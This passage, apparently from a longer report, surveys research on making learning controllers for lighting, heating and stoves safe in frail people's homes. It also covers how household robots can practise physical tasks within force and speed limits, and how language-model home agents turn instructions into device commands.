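After the fourth test without a correction, the estimated cost of the low setting is below the 0.4 cents for medium, so low becomes the normal setting. Tests happen about once in 20 decisions, so this change takes around 80 decisions, while a single correction restores medium. Losing a saving much faster than gaining one is sensible if the resident can be relied on to complain.

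The lighting controller ran for 24 days. Its energy cost fell fairly steadily, but its discomfort cost fluctuated, at least partly because a programming error assigned some costs to the wrong decisions. Mozer corrected the error during the run, and both costs then settled at a low level. The evidence that ACHE could satisfy a resident therefore comes from the last part of one run in one house, where the resident had built the system and knew what it was doing. Mozer tested the heating controller only in simulation, using real records of occupancy and outdoor temperature. Its total cost was lower than that of three alternative policies.

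Companies now use the same kind of test in larger buildings. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes software that makes small changes to thermostat settings. The software counts a change as a success if it lowers energy use and no one responds, and as a failure if someone overrides it.

### The same test on the way to the bathroom

Mozer's approach relied on some features of lighting that seem too obvious to mention in a healthy adult's home but may not hold for a frail person. For example, a woman of 86 who uses a walking frame and goes to the bathroom twice a night would make 730 trips a year. If ACHE made one lighting decision per trip, it would dim the light on about 36 of them.

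ACHE treated each decision separately because a later setting undoes an earlier one. A lamp can return to full brightness instantly, but that would not undo a hip injury if a resident tripped over a rug while the light was dim.

Mozer also assumed that a wrong setting was trivial to correct. The woman has both hands on her walking frame, and the switch may be behind her by the time she notices how dark the corridor is. ACHE's first action is worse than its later tests because it would leave her in the dark on her first trip.

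The last assumption, that the lighting barely changes what the resident does, can fail. A woman who finds the corridor frightening may stay in bed until morning or stop drinking in the evening. ACHE would then record fewer trips, fewer corrections and lower bills, all of which would look like success. A learning system can correct a wrong estimate if its data stay representative, but here the experiment changes the behaviour being recorded.

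A controller could still learn to adjust a resident's lights. It could test dimmer settings in the living room while the resident watches television, and keep the route to the bathroom at a fixed brightness all night, though someone has to specify that route.

### Rules that the learner can't change

*Managing Adaptive Versatile Environments*, by Youngblood, Cook and Holder, describes how MavHome, a home control system at the University of Texas at Arlington, worked in the mid-2000s. MavHome learned a resident's habits from sensor records, predicted the resident's next action and tried to perform it first. Before any command reached a device, a separate program called ARBITER checked it against a list of rules. Some rules were for safety, such as never setting the heater to 120 °F (49 °C). Others recorded the resident's wishes, such as never turning off the night light.

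ARBITER blocked any action that broke a rule and reported the violation to the part of the system that had proposed it, which then became less likely to make the same choice again. Without this feedback, the system could keep proposing to turn a corridor lamp off when it should be turning it up. The rule would keep the lamp on, but the corridor would stay dim. With feedback, the system can learn to make more useful proposals, and the rule still applies even if it doesn't.

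The predictor was 99.99% accurate on test data from the recorded set but only 40–60% accurate on a live stream of events, which is a good reason for an outside check. In a simulated replay of one resident's day, the full system cut the number of times the resident had to operate a light from 18 to five. But fewer switch presses don't show that the automation was safe, and Youngblood and colleagues don't report how many actions ARBITER blocked.

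In the smaller trial with real people, three students lived one after another in the project's campus apartment. The team didn't automate anything for the first, because it was still getting the sensors to work and looking for patterns. The second lived with automation for two weeks, with ARBITER running alongside a basic decision-maker that did not adapt. This stay tested the rules in an occupied home, but not the feedback from the rules to the learner.

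A rule engine also depends on the sensors and the network. MavHome's motion detectors located a resident correctly at least 95% of the time, but only when that person was alone. A rule against switching off the light in an occupied room could therefore fail when a carer visits. With an early version of the software that helped components find one another, close to half of the components failed to connect or communicate at any given time. If the rule is "do nothing unless ARBITER approves", such a failure leaves every device as it is, which is fine for a night light that is on but dangerous for a heater that is already too hot.

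### Taking the rules from habit

Most households will not write rules for every device, so the Jarvis system (Mudgerikar and Bertino, 2020) works out the rules from what residents normally do. It learns to use all the connected devices in a home to save energy or money, or to control temperature.

*Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) explains that Jarvis starts with a supervised learning phase. The resident performs or approves each action, and Jarvis records the state of the house and the action that followed. A neural network removes harmless oddities, such as a device malfunction, using examples the resident has labelled. Jarvis then treats a combination of state and action as safe if it appears more often than a set threshold, and gives every other combination a probability of zero.

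Jarvis then explores in a simulated copy of the house, without running the real devices, and uses only the combinations on the safe list. Its score for each step is the benefit that the resident asked for, such as lower electricity use, minus an estimate of the inconvenience. For each device, the inconvenience grows with the gap between when the resident would normally have used it and when Jarvis does. Running a dishwasher at 3 a.m. for cheap electricity adds only a small penalty if the resident doesn't mind waiting for plates.

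This avoids ACHE's dark first visit, since a resident who always walks to the bathroom with the light on never adds walking there in the dark to the safe list. But habit is a poor guide to what is safe in an emergency. If nobody unlocked the front door while the resident was lying on the floor during the learning phase, Jarvis can't unlock it for paramedics in that situation. Habits can also be dangerous. A man in the early stages of dementia may leave the kitchen with a hob on often enough during the learning phase for the software to list it as safe, so somebody else should supervise that phase for him.

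Mudgerikar and Bertino tested Jarvis on 214 safety and security violations that researchers had compiled by hand, drawing on earlier work. Jarvis detected all of them and correctly distinguished 99.2% of harmless anomalies and malfunctions from real violations.

The 214 cases were dangers that researchers had already thought of, and people tend to think of clear-cut ones, such as a door unlocking while everyone is asleep. A perfect score on a random sample of everything that could go wrong in homes would mean, with 95% confidence, that Jarvis misses fewer than about 1.4% of violations, but this list doesn't support that estimate. The score is good evidence that the program does what its designers intended. It can't reveal a danger that is missing from the list or already among the resident's habits. Because Jarvis blocks nearly everything unfamiliar, catching an invented violation is easier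 for it than allowing an unfamiliar action that somebody urgently needs, which the test didn't measure because every case was a violation.

### Heating in simulation

Heating has attracted more work than lighting because it uses far more energy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024) simulated an older, poorly insulated building and a newer one, each with a heat pump. The controller chose the pump's water temperature every 15 minutes and had to use as little electricity as possible while holding the rooms at 20 °C. The team called a result acceptable if the room temperature differed from this target by less than 0.05 °C on average over a year and never by more than 2.5 °C.

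One study compared several heating controllers, with the learning ones trained for up to 10,000 simulated days, or about 27 years. CSAC-LB, the study's preferred algorithm, treats a limit on total discomfort as a separate constraint, and the pressure to turn up the heat rises steeply once predicted discomfort passes the limit. SAC-Lag handles the same constraint with a penalty weight that it adjusts as it learns. Two simpler versions subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the room breaks the limit, 2 points in one version and 30 in the other. Model predictive control calculates the best plan from an engineer's model of the building instead of learning by trial. The comparison included random errors in the controllers' readings.

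| Controller | Older building: kWh a year | Average and largest deviation | Newer building: kWh a year | Average and largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAC-LB | 3,608 | 0.060 and 2.4 °C | 1,312 | 0.045 and 1.3 °C |
| SAC-Lag | 3,584 | 0.199 and 3.5 °C | 797 | 0.559 and 5.7 °C |
| Fixed penalty of 2 | 4,017 | 0.004 and 1.8 °C | 1,569 | 0.000 and 0.1 °C |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 5,542 | 0.000 and 0.2 °C | 2,588 | 0.000 and 0.0 °C |
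| Model predictive control | 4,450 | 0.010 and 2.0 °C | 1,819 | 0.031 and 3.2 °C |

Zhang and colleagues prefer CSAC-LB because it balances energy and comfort best, though in the older building it slightly exceeded their own limit on the average. They explain that the acceptable policy with the lowest energy use lies on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and that CSAC-LB is good at exploring along that boundary. That seems a doubtful advantage in a frail person's bedroom, where I would lean towards the controller with a fixed penalty of 2, which they rate lower. In the newer building, it stayed within a tenth of a degree all year and used 257 kWh more than CSAC-LB, or about €77 at 30 cents per kWh.

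### Heating in real homes

Few learning heating controllers have run in real homes. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found four earlier residential trials in peer-reviewed work, lasting 43 days in total.

| Trial | Days | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | 3 | Cooling matched to solar power, with lower peaks sent to the grid |
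| Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | 11–21% lower cost than a simulated baseline |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | 26–32% less energy without loss of comfort |
| West Lafayette, 2025 (Mulayim and colleagues) | 30 | 22% less energy with modestly more discomfort |

In the West Lafayette trial, a learning controller and model predictive control each ran the heat pump in an occupied Indiana town house for about a month. The learning controller saved 22% of the energy that the existing controller would have used, and model predictive control saved 20%. But the residents were somewhat less comfortable when the learning controller was running, and model predictive control did better once the team adjusted the savings for comfort. With only one house and about a month per controller, the trial can't settle which method is better.

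The restrictions on the learner are more useful to other designers than the two-point difference. The learner first imitated past data from the house, so it didn't start with random actions. It then learned a model of how the house warms and cools, and used it to plan. It chose a level of electrical power, which the software turned into an ordinary thermostat setting, so it never operated the heat pump directly. It raised that setting in steps to avoid triggering the inefficient backup heater.

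The extra layer made learning harder. Mulayim and colleagues list the mismatch between the chosen action and what the equipment did among their main difficulties, along with starting safely and keeping the learning data sound. If a learner requests one level of heating and the thermostat delivers another, the learner can wrongly attribute a cold room to the level it requested, much as ACHE learned the wrong thing when a programming error misplaced the costs.

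Controllers in grid-interactive buildings, which shift their electricity use to help the power network, have another reason to let a house cool. A controller might heat the house early and then reduce heating during the evening peak. In places with electric heating, the network is under most strain on the coldest evenings, when a house also loses heat fastest.

### Why an average can hide a dangerous night

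The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines give 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population during cold seasons in temperate and colder countries, with the caveat that older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need a higher minimum. Cold narrows the blood vessels and raises blood pressure, and warming a home in the afternoon doesn't undo the strain of a cold night.

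Zhang and colleagues' limit of 0.05 °C on the yearly average error allows 438 degree-hours of error over the 8,760 hours of a year. A controller could therefore keep a room at 17.5 °C for 175 hours, a full week of January below the guideline, and still meet both this limit and the 2.5 °C limit on the largest deviation. If SAC-Lag's largest error in the newer building was on the cold side, the room would have been at 14.3 °C.

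Averaging over rooms causes a similar problem. The simulation treats each building as a single zone, so a warm living room could offset a cold bedroom and the figures would not show it.

For an older resident, a better constraint is a minimum temperature that holds at every moment in the room the person is using. It needs a margin for sensor error. If the sensor can read half a degree too high and the minimum is 18 °C, the controller has to keep the reading at 18.5 °C or above. The constraint also needs an upper limit, since older people are at particular risk in hot rooms. A simple thermostat can serve as the backup policy.

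Trials with healthy volunteers are a poor guide to where these limits should be. Clear, Friday and colleagues replaced the heating controls of eight undergraduates for 50 days in early 2013 to study how people adapt to less tightly controlled temperatures. A student who feels cold can put on a jumper or go to the library, but someone who can't get out of bed without a hoist can do neither, and may not feel how cold the room has become.

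### Devices that are safe alone and dangerous together

A house can become dangerous even if every device in it obeys its own limits. *Better Safe than Sorry*, by Norris, Hussain and Tan, lists four ways connected devices go wrong, and each could plausibly happen in a frail person's home.

| Cause | Possible example |
|---|---|
| A poorly defined rule | "Turn everything off at 11 p.m." also cuts the power to a pressure-relief mattress |
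| Conflicting apps | One app locks the front door at night while another tries to unlock it because of smoke |
| Physical interaction | A portable heater warms the hall thermostat, so the central heating goes off and the bedroom cools |
| Unintentional interference by a person | A carer hangs a coat over a motion sensor, and the lights go off in an occupied room |

Learning makes these problems harder to predict, because several devices may experiment at once. Suppose ten devices each explore independently on 5% of nights. At least one will explore on about 40% of nights, and two or more will explore on about 31 nights a year. If the resident complains on a night when several devices are exploring, the software may not be able to identify which one caused the problem.

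Checking every combination of sensor and device states in advance isn't practical. Youngblood and colleagues calculate that ten motion sensors and five lights, each with two states, have 32,768 combinations, which would take nearly five and a half minutes to check at a hundredth of a second each. Their test sites had about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Jarvis doesn't need to check them all because it allows only combinations it has already observed, but the more devices a house has, the smaller the share of harmless combinations it will observe.

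Two simpler measures would help. Designers can limit the result instead of each device, so that a minimum bedroom temperature applies whether the cause of the cold is the radiator, the window or the fan. They can also let only one device experiment at a time, which slows learning but makes it clear what caused a complaint. Rules about different devices still need an order of priority. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani give the example of a policy that keeps the front door locked while everyone is asleep. In a fire, that policy must be overridden.

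### Stoves that switch themselves off

A hob left on by mistake is one of the clearest cases for automatic control in the home of someone with cognitive decline. Common shut-off devices work without learning. One kind cuts the power when a motion sensor has detected nobody in the kitchen for a set number of minutes, and another measures the heat above the hob.

Checking each action separately would miss the danger of an unattended hob, because switching on a hob, leaving the kitchen and sitting down are all ordinary. The danger comes from how long the hob stays on with nobody there, and a plain timer already tracks how long it has been on. Jarvis chooses its actions from the current state and the time of day, and Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that complex systems may need to consider longer sequences of events.

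Learning could still make a hob's shut-off timer less annoying. Suppose the timer allows five minutes, and the resident often leaves soup to simmer for seven. A system that learns from corrections would extend the time, which risks a fire because a pan of oil on full heat can ignite within minutes. Trying shorter times is safe only up to a point, because if the hob keeps switching off halfway through dinner, the resident may eat undercooked chicken or give up cooking.

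The safest arrangement lets software turn the hob off but allows only a person standing at it to turn it back on. With gas, the valve must also stay shut until someone is there to relight the flame. A resident who has forgotten why the hob went off may restart it and walk away again, so the time limit must start again after every restart, and a relative or carer should be told about repeated shut-offs.

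## How can a robot practise physical tasks within reach of people?

A heating controller tries out one number at a time, but a robot arm has to find out where to push, grip and pull, and most of its early attempts will fail. In *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, Nguyen and Kemp (2012) let a PR2, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, make those attempts by itself. It learned to work three light switches and two drawers in the Aware Home, a house Georgia Tech built for testing new technology, and one more switch in a laboratory.

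### Behaviours that undo each other

A person began each session by pointing a green laser at the switch or drawer. The robot tried points around that spot and checked the results itself. It judged that a switch had worked if the camera image became much brighter or darker, and that a drawer had opened if the gripper pulled it at least 10 cm. The robot used these results to train a classifier, a program that predicts from a picture which points will work. It then tried the point the classifier was least sure about, because it would learn the most from that attempt.

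Between rounds, the robot drove to one of eight places in the room and back so that its parking position would vary. It varied by about 2 cm, enough for a memorised movement to miss a switch 0.8 cm wide.

Each behaviour, such as opening one particular drawer, took between 51 and 145 attempts. Across all 12 behaviours the robot made 1,045 attempts, of which 687 failed. It then succeeded on the first try in 100 of 110 test trials. In the other ten, it retrained itself on the failure and succeeded on the second try.

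A failure rate of two in three was acceptable because the failures had little effect. The arm yielded when it met resistance and stopped based on readings from its touch sensors, so a typical mistake was a fingertip sliding over the wrong part of a switch plate.

The robot learned its behaviours in pairs, each undoing the other. Once it managed to open a drawer, it switched to practising closing it. This works only if closing can start from every state in which opening ends, and vice versa. If closing sometimes left the drawer jammed at an angle, the robot would be stuck until somebody freed the drawer. In the experiments, people stepped in only to pause and restart the robot when its batteries ran low.

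A pair of opposite actions, such as turning a light on and off, restores the device but cannot undo a person's fall in the meantime. The same is true of ACHE's dimmed lamps. While learning to use one ornate switch, the robot turned the light on 38 times and off 40 times.

Nguyen and Kemp also propose letting the robot practise only a few kinds of behaviour, and only in parts of the home that users have marked as safe. Their experiments tested whether the robot could learn, but not whether such zones protect people. A zone can become unsafe after a resident marks it, for example if a toddler crawls up to a drawer an hour later and puts a hand in it. A practice zone therefore needs set hours of use and a sensor that stops the robot when someone enters.

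The contents of the zone also matter. Where two drawers sat one above the other, the robot learned to pull either handle, because its test for success couldn't distinguish between them. If the lower drawer had held knives or pills, opening it would still have counted as a success.

Many household tasks can't be fully undone. A robot can't put a sliced loaf back together or return spilled tea to the pot. It can lower a person it has just lifted, but that won't heal a bruise or skin tear caused by the lift. The first attempts at such tasks have to use stand-ins, such as dry sugar for water or a weighted dummy for a person, or take place outside the home.

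### How fast may the arm move?

A bad attempt can still hit somebody, so practice also needs limits that hold no matter how wrong the robot's prediction was. Standards for industrial robots offer two such limits.

Speed-and-separation monitoring slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they touch. Suppose someone walks at 1 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 0.5 m/s, and the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop. The gap could shrink by up to 75 cm in that time, so the robot must begin responding while the person is still more than 75 cm away. This method suits practice in a marked zone but not in a small bathroom, where people would be so close that the robot would hardly ever move.

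Power-and-force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision shouldn't hurt. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, give the formula for the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

- v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other.
- F is the largest force allowed on the part of the body that the robot might hit.
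- k is the stiffness of that part, treated as a spring.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective mass of the body part, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R, through 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the formula from a simple model of a collision, in which the robot and the body part are two masses with a spring between them. At maximum compression, the spring has absorbed ½μv² of energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the speed limit.

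If an arm has 18 kg of moving parts and carries a 1 kg bowl, m_R under the standard is half the moving mass plus the load, or 10 kg. For the face, F is 65 N, k is 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and m_H is 4.4 kg. The reduced mass is therefore 3.06 kg, and v = 65 / √(3.06 × 75,000) = 0.14 m/s. At that speed, the arm takes nearly four seconds to reach half a metre.

| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit for this arm |
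|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.18 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.39 m/s |

These speeds are based on the limits for slow, sustained pressing. The standard allows more force in a brief blow. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 N during the first half-second and 140 N after that.

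A hand trapped against a table is in more danger because the robot can't push it aside. The formula treats the trapped hand as having a very large mass m_H, so μ rises to the robot's full 10 kg and the speed limit for this arm is 0.16 m/s. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates limits of 0.13 and 0.16 m/s for two industrial arms coming down on a trapped hand. It doubles those limits for a free hand, which is cautious because a free hand also moves away when struck.

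The speed limit accounts only for the force of impact. Adding a full 2 kg kettle to the load lowers the limit for the face only from 0.136 to 0.132 m/s, because the formula doesn't account for the risk that boiling water will scald someone.

The formula also includes the person's movement. A child who runs face first into a motionless arm at 2 m/s exceeds the limit about 15 times over, and the robot can't prevent this by slowing down because it is already still. Zanella and colleagues use the same case to show that safety depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Padding would still help, because a cover as soft as the face would halve the combined stiffness and raise the speed limit by about 40%.

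### Whose pain set the limits

The force limits come largely from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force at which each person began to feel pain. The standard sets the limits for brief contact at no less than twice those for slow pressing. No children or frail people took part in the experiment, so the measurements don't show that the limits protect them.

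If an 85-year-old's face tolerated only half the force, the permitted speed would halve to 0.07 m/s. Pain is also a poor guide for people with brittle bones or thin skin, because a force that doesn't hurt a healthy adult may injure them. For children, the formula can permit too high a speed. A child's head is lighter than an adult's, which makes μ smaller, so entering the child's weight without lowering F would let the robot move faster.

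The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, incorporated these rules, which had been in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits didn't change. The revision dropped the idea that a robot can be safe for shared work in itself, so engineers now have to assess each application, and a new task that a household robot teaches itself is an application nobody has assessed.

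### Leaving only safe movements to choose from

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) redefines what the policy can propose so that every available movement respects the constraints, instead of using a safety filter to correct unsafe movements.

Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), by some of the same researchers, explains the idea with a sphere. A point that starts on the surface of a sphere and moves only along it will stay on it, whichever way it turns. The researchers turn the constraints into a surface of this kind, called the constraint manifold, and let the robot explore along it.

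Suppose an arm must stay at least 20 cm from a person. In the original version of the method, the gap in metres would be written as:

gap = 0.2 + s²/2

The learner controls an extra number, s, and the gap is 0.2 + s²/2 metres. Because a square is never negative, the gap can't fall below 20 cm. The arm's approach speed is s multiplied by how fast s is falling. If the learner lowers s by 0.5 per second, the arm approaches at 0.5 m/s when the gap is 70 cm (s = 1), at 0.15 m/s when it is 24.5 cm (s = 0.3), and not at all at 20 cm. Even if the learner tries commands at random, the arm will still slow to a halt.

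In this version, s and −s give the same gap, so the same command could move the arm in opposite directions, which made learning harder. Liu and colleagues replaced the formula with one that avoids the ambiguity and doesn't alter the arm's movements until it comes near a limit. They also accounted for the speed of people and objects that the robot doesn't control, so that the arm gives way when someone moves towards it. A neural network estimates the distance between points on the robot and the person's body.

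Researchers trained a simulated two-armed robot, TIAGo++, to deliver a cup of water to a table while a person moved around nearby. The person's movements came from recordings of someone who paid no attention to the robot. Over two million training steps, the robot averaged about nine collisions. That is very few for a robot learning from scratch, but it would still be too many for a real robot in a kitchen with people.

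The trained policy then controlled a real robot beside a real person, who looked at a phone while reaching for an object. In 25 trials the robot never touched the person, and its closest approach averaged 18.5 cm. In 96% of the trials it didn't spill the granulated sugar used in place of water. With so few trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. The trials show that a policy trained this way can work near a person, but they didn't test whether a robot can safely train there, because the real robot wasn't learning during them.

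A motion-capture system also gave the robot the person's exact position. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs near-perfect perception and a controller that follows commands precisely. A resident under a blanket, half hidden by a wheelchair, is much harder to locate.

Even with perfect sensors, the guarantee is limited because it applies to only one step at a time. Robohub's article compares the robot to an animal that dodges each predator in turn until the pack surrounds it. Similarly, an arm that backs away from one person after another could end up trapped against a wall.

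### Practising somewhere else first

Learning a task from scratch on a real robot takes too long and involves too many mistakes, so most recent work moves part of the practice off the robot. The risk to people nearby depends on which part is still done on the robot.

#### Simulated movements, real tasks

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses a crude simulator that takes less than 20 minutes to set up. The simulator contains a table or a whiteboard but no rubbish to sweep up or marks to wipe, so the robot learns basic movements there rather than the task itself. Each movement changes one thing, such as where the robot stands or where its hand is. The training subtracts points for large or jerky movements, collisions and excessive force.

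On the real robot, the learner picks one of 1,024 combinations of these basic movements and follows it for five seconds, instead of setting 17 motor commands ten times a second. Fifty minutes of practice therefore involve only about 600 choices. Because the basic movements stay fixed throughout, a manufacturer could test them thoroughly before the robot reached a home.

The team compared this method with two others that had the same 50 minutes on the real robot. One learned only on the robot, and the other started with a policy trained on the full task in simulation.

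| Task | SLAC | All learning on the real robot | Full task in simulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9 successes, 1 violation | 0 successes, 8 violations | 4 successes, 34 violations |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8 successes, 4 violations | 0 successes, 22 violations | 2 successes, 37 violations |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9 successes, 0 violations | 0 successes, 6 violations | 3 successes, 26 violations |
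| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7 successes, 0 violations | 0 successes, 9 violations | 0 successes, 33 violations |

Successes are out of ten tests after training, and violations are breaches of the safety constraints during training. The last column shows that practising in simulation first doesn't always make training safer. The policy with the most simulated practice broke the constraints more often than the one with none, perhaps because it acted more boldly on habits from simulation that didn't fit the real world.

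SLAC's five violations in 200 minutes amount to one every 40 minutes. Four happened in the task with an obstacle, which is most like working near a person, except that a person moves. SLAC penalises collisions during training but doesn't forbid them, so the basic movements can still cause one. A robot practising this way in a home would need a separate speed limit and an empty room.

#### Imagined practice

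*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action. The system being trained, a vision-language-action model, proposes 16 courses of action for each instruction, and the world model generates a video of how each would turn out. One network then scores whether the task looks finished, and another estimates the chance that the robot touches an obstacle at each step.

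The training favours courses of action that finish the task and penalises predicted contact. The penalty automatically grows while the average predicted risk is above a budget of 0.2 and shrinks while the risk is below it.

The robot can learn what a collision looks like from simulation, without hitting anything real. The researchers trained the world model on 1,500 simulated episodes for each group of tasks, half of which included a collision. The real robot provided only 50 demonstrations per task, none with a collision.

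In tests on real arms, the trained model completed 76% of 50 trials of tasks such as putting bread in a toaster. It completed 70% without touching a box in its path, so three of the 38 completed trials involved contact with the box. The same model trained only on demonstrations completed 20% of trials, and 10% without touching the box.

Counting only the tasks that a robot finishes safely is reasonable for a buyer, but a bystander cares about every collision. AEGIS, a safety filter based on control barrier functions, was the best system at avoiding collisions in the simulated tests. Averaged over the 16 tasks in the paper's training layouts, AEGIS avoided all contact in 82% of episodes and *SafeDojo* in 73%. In layouts new to both systems, the figures were 89% and 74%. However, AEGIS finished only about a third of its tasks. A care home might well accept a robot that often fails to finish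 its tasks if the alternative hits something in a quarter of its attempts.

The predicted risk is also crude. The network learned from labels that recorded only whether contact happened, so it can't distinguish a brush against a sleeve from a blow to the head. The obstacle in the real tests was a stationary box. Errors in the imagined videos build up over time, which makes longer tasks harder to judge. Finding out how hard the robot presses, and what happens when someone moves, still requires tests on the physical robot.

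#### Checking each action before trying it

Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, leave the practice on the real robot but check every action first. The robot watches one video of a person doing a task, such as opening a fridge and putting a bottle inside, and splits it into stages. A robot's arm isn't built like a human one, so copying the person directly never completed any of the seven tasks they tested. The robot has to search for movements that work:

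1. It generates several movements similar to the person's.
2. A set of neural networks, trained in simulation, predicts whether each movement would cause a particular kind of failure, such as a collision, too much force or a lost grip.
3. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest predicted risk.
4. If every movement looks too risky, it reverses its last one and tries a different route.
5. After 50 actions without a way forward, it goes back to the point where it took hold of the object and tries another grip.

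Step 4 applies the idea behind the paired behaviours to a single movement. The search then largely resets itself, as long as reversing the movement restores the previous state. As Bahety and colleagues point out, the robot can't undo dropping a glass by reversing.

A person watched the trials and flagged unsafe actions, which made up 0.6% of all actions, compared with 14.2% when the robot explored without the check. The robot completed two to five of its five attempts at each task, and took about 15 minutes to adapt each stage that involved handling an object.

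Even if only 0.6% of exploratory actions are unsafe, a task that takes 100 of them has a 45% chance of including at least one unsafe action, assuming errors are independent. Some unsafe actions, such as bending a joint to its limit, would endanger only the robot. But the networks predict only the kinds of failure that the researchers listed in advance, and none of those involves a person moving into the robot's path.

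A robot can store the grip or movement that worked so it doesn't have to search again. This cut exploratory actions on later attempts by up to 67%. In a home, the robot could then do the risky part of its learning once, while the resident is out.

### When touching the person is the task

Feeding, dressing and lifting are among the most useful things a robot could do for a disabled or older person, and they are the hardest to practise. None of the learning robots above practised on such a person. Most of their safety measures prevent contact, so they would also prevent these tasks; for example, an arm that must stay 20 cm away can't bring a spoon to someone's mouth.

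Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, review research on tasks that need sustained contact, such as massage. They explain that the physics changes abruptly on touch and when something that was stuck begins to slide. A safety formula that holds while the arm moves through the air often fails at those moments. They also report a shortage of detailed data on failures and near misses during contact, which a learner would need to predict harm.

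Contact also creates a conflict between holding an exact position and limiting force. Suppose a robot washing someone's chest misjudges where the skin is and aims for a point 10 mm beneath it. If the chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm, a rigid arm would press with 250 N, well above the limit of 140 N. An arm that behaves like a soft spring of 0.5 N/mm would press with only about 5 N. Engineers call this impedance control. It lets a robot learn where to move while a component outside the policy limits the arm's stiffness, so that an error in position produces little force.

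Each care task has its own gaps:

- **Feeding** brings the robot to the face, which has the lowest force limit of any body region in the standard. A fork makes matters worse, because it concentrates the force on a few small points. The standard has separate limits on pressure for this reason. Someone with a swallowing disorder can choke on food that the robot delivered perfectly gently.
- **Dressing** hides the arm that the robot needs to see. If a sleeve catches on a thumb, the robot may feel only a slight pull at first, and a person who has had a stroke may not feel it at all.
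- **Lifting** goes beyond what the contact limits can sensibly govern. A person who weighs 60 kg exerts a force of about 590 N, and the limit for the back and shoulders is 210 N. A robot would have to spread the load over at least three regions of the body just to stay within the limits, and it can't let go if something feels wrong.

A mannequin can stand in for the person during early practice, and a healthy volunteer after that. Neither behaves quite like the people who most need the help. A mannequin doesn't cough or turn its head, and a volunteer can pull away from a sleeve that is twisting an elbow. The riskiest movements should therefore be settled before the robot starts working with the person it will care for. A robot that lifts people could still learn how slowly a resident likes to be raised, within a range that a carer has set, without experimenting with how it holds them.

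## Can a system built on a language model recognise a household hazard before it acts?

A robot arm can safely carry a dry sponge over an extension lead, but if it carries a full cup of water along the same path, a spill could start a fire or give someone a shock. Limits on speed, force and distance would either allow both trips or block both, because the difference in danger comes from what the arm is holding and what lies beneath it.

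No designer could list every dangerous pair of objects in a home, but language models learn many of these pairs from their training text. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently for a cup of water and a dry sponge. The same approach stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave. However, recent tests show that systems often don't apply such knowledge when they act.

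### How an instruction becomes an action

In a smart home, a language model sends structured commands to software that operates the devices. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models in a simulation of this setup. When someone says that the dining room "feels like a steamer", for example, the agent looks up which devices are in the room, reads their current state, and sends a command that names a device, an operation and a value. The simulator rejects the command if the device has no such operation or the value is out of range. A check like this would block an oven setting of 900 °C, but not one of 220 °C with a plastic tray inside.

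A control task succeeds only if the right devices end in the right state and every other device stays as it was. The best model, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, succeeded in 85.2% of the 1,100 tasks. Rules that run later, such as turning on the staircase lights when a sensor detects motion, were the hardest, and the same model got only 64% of them right. Given a summary of the home in advance, it scored 95.3% in small flats but 83.8% in a home with 135 devices. The benchmark measures whether models follow commands correctly, not whether they notice danger, but a faulty rule for the staircase lights could cause a fall even when the request is harmless.

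Another simulated test, HomeBench, has a category that mixes valid and invalid commands for several devices. The best model scored 38% in that category, according to Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*. They connected their own agents to Home Assistant, a popular open-source control program, through an interface that also reaches automations and integrations. Home Assistant has a narrower interface for language models, which covers only the devices that the household has exposed. The narrower interface is the better default in a frail person's home, because commands hidden in the surroundings, such as speech from a television, are a known risk and narrow permissions limit their effect.

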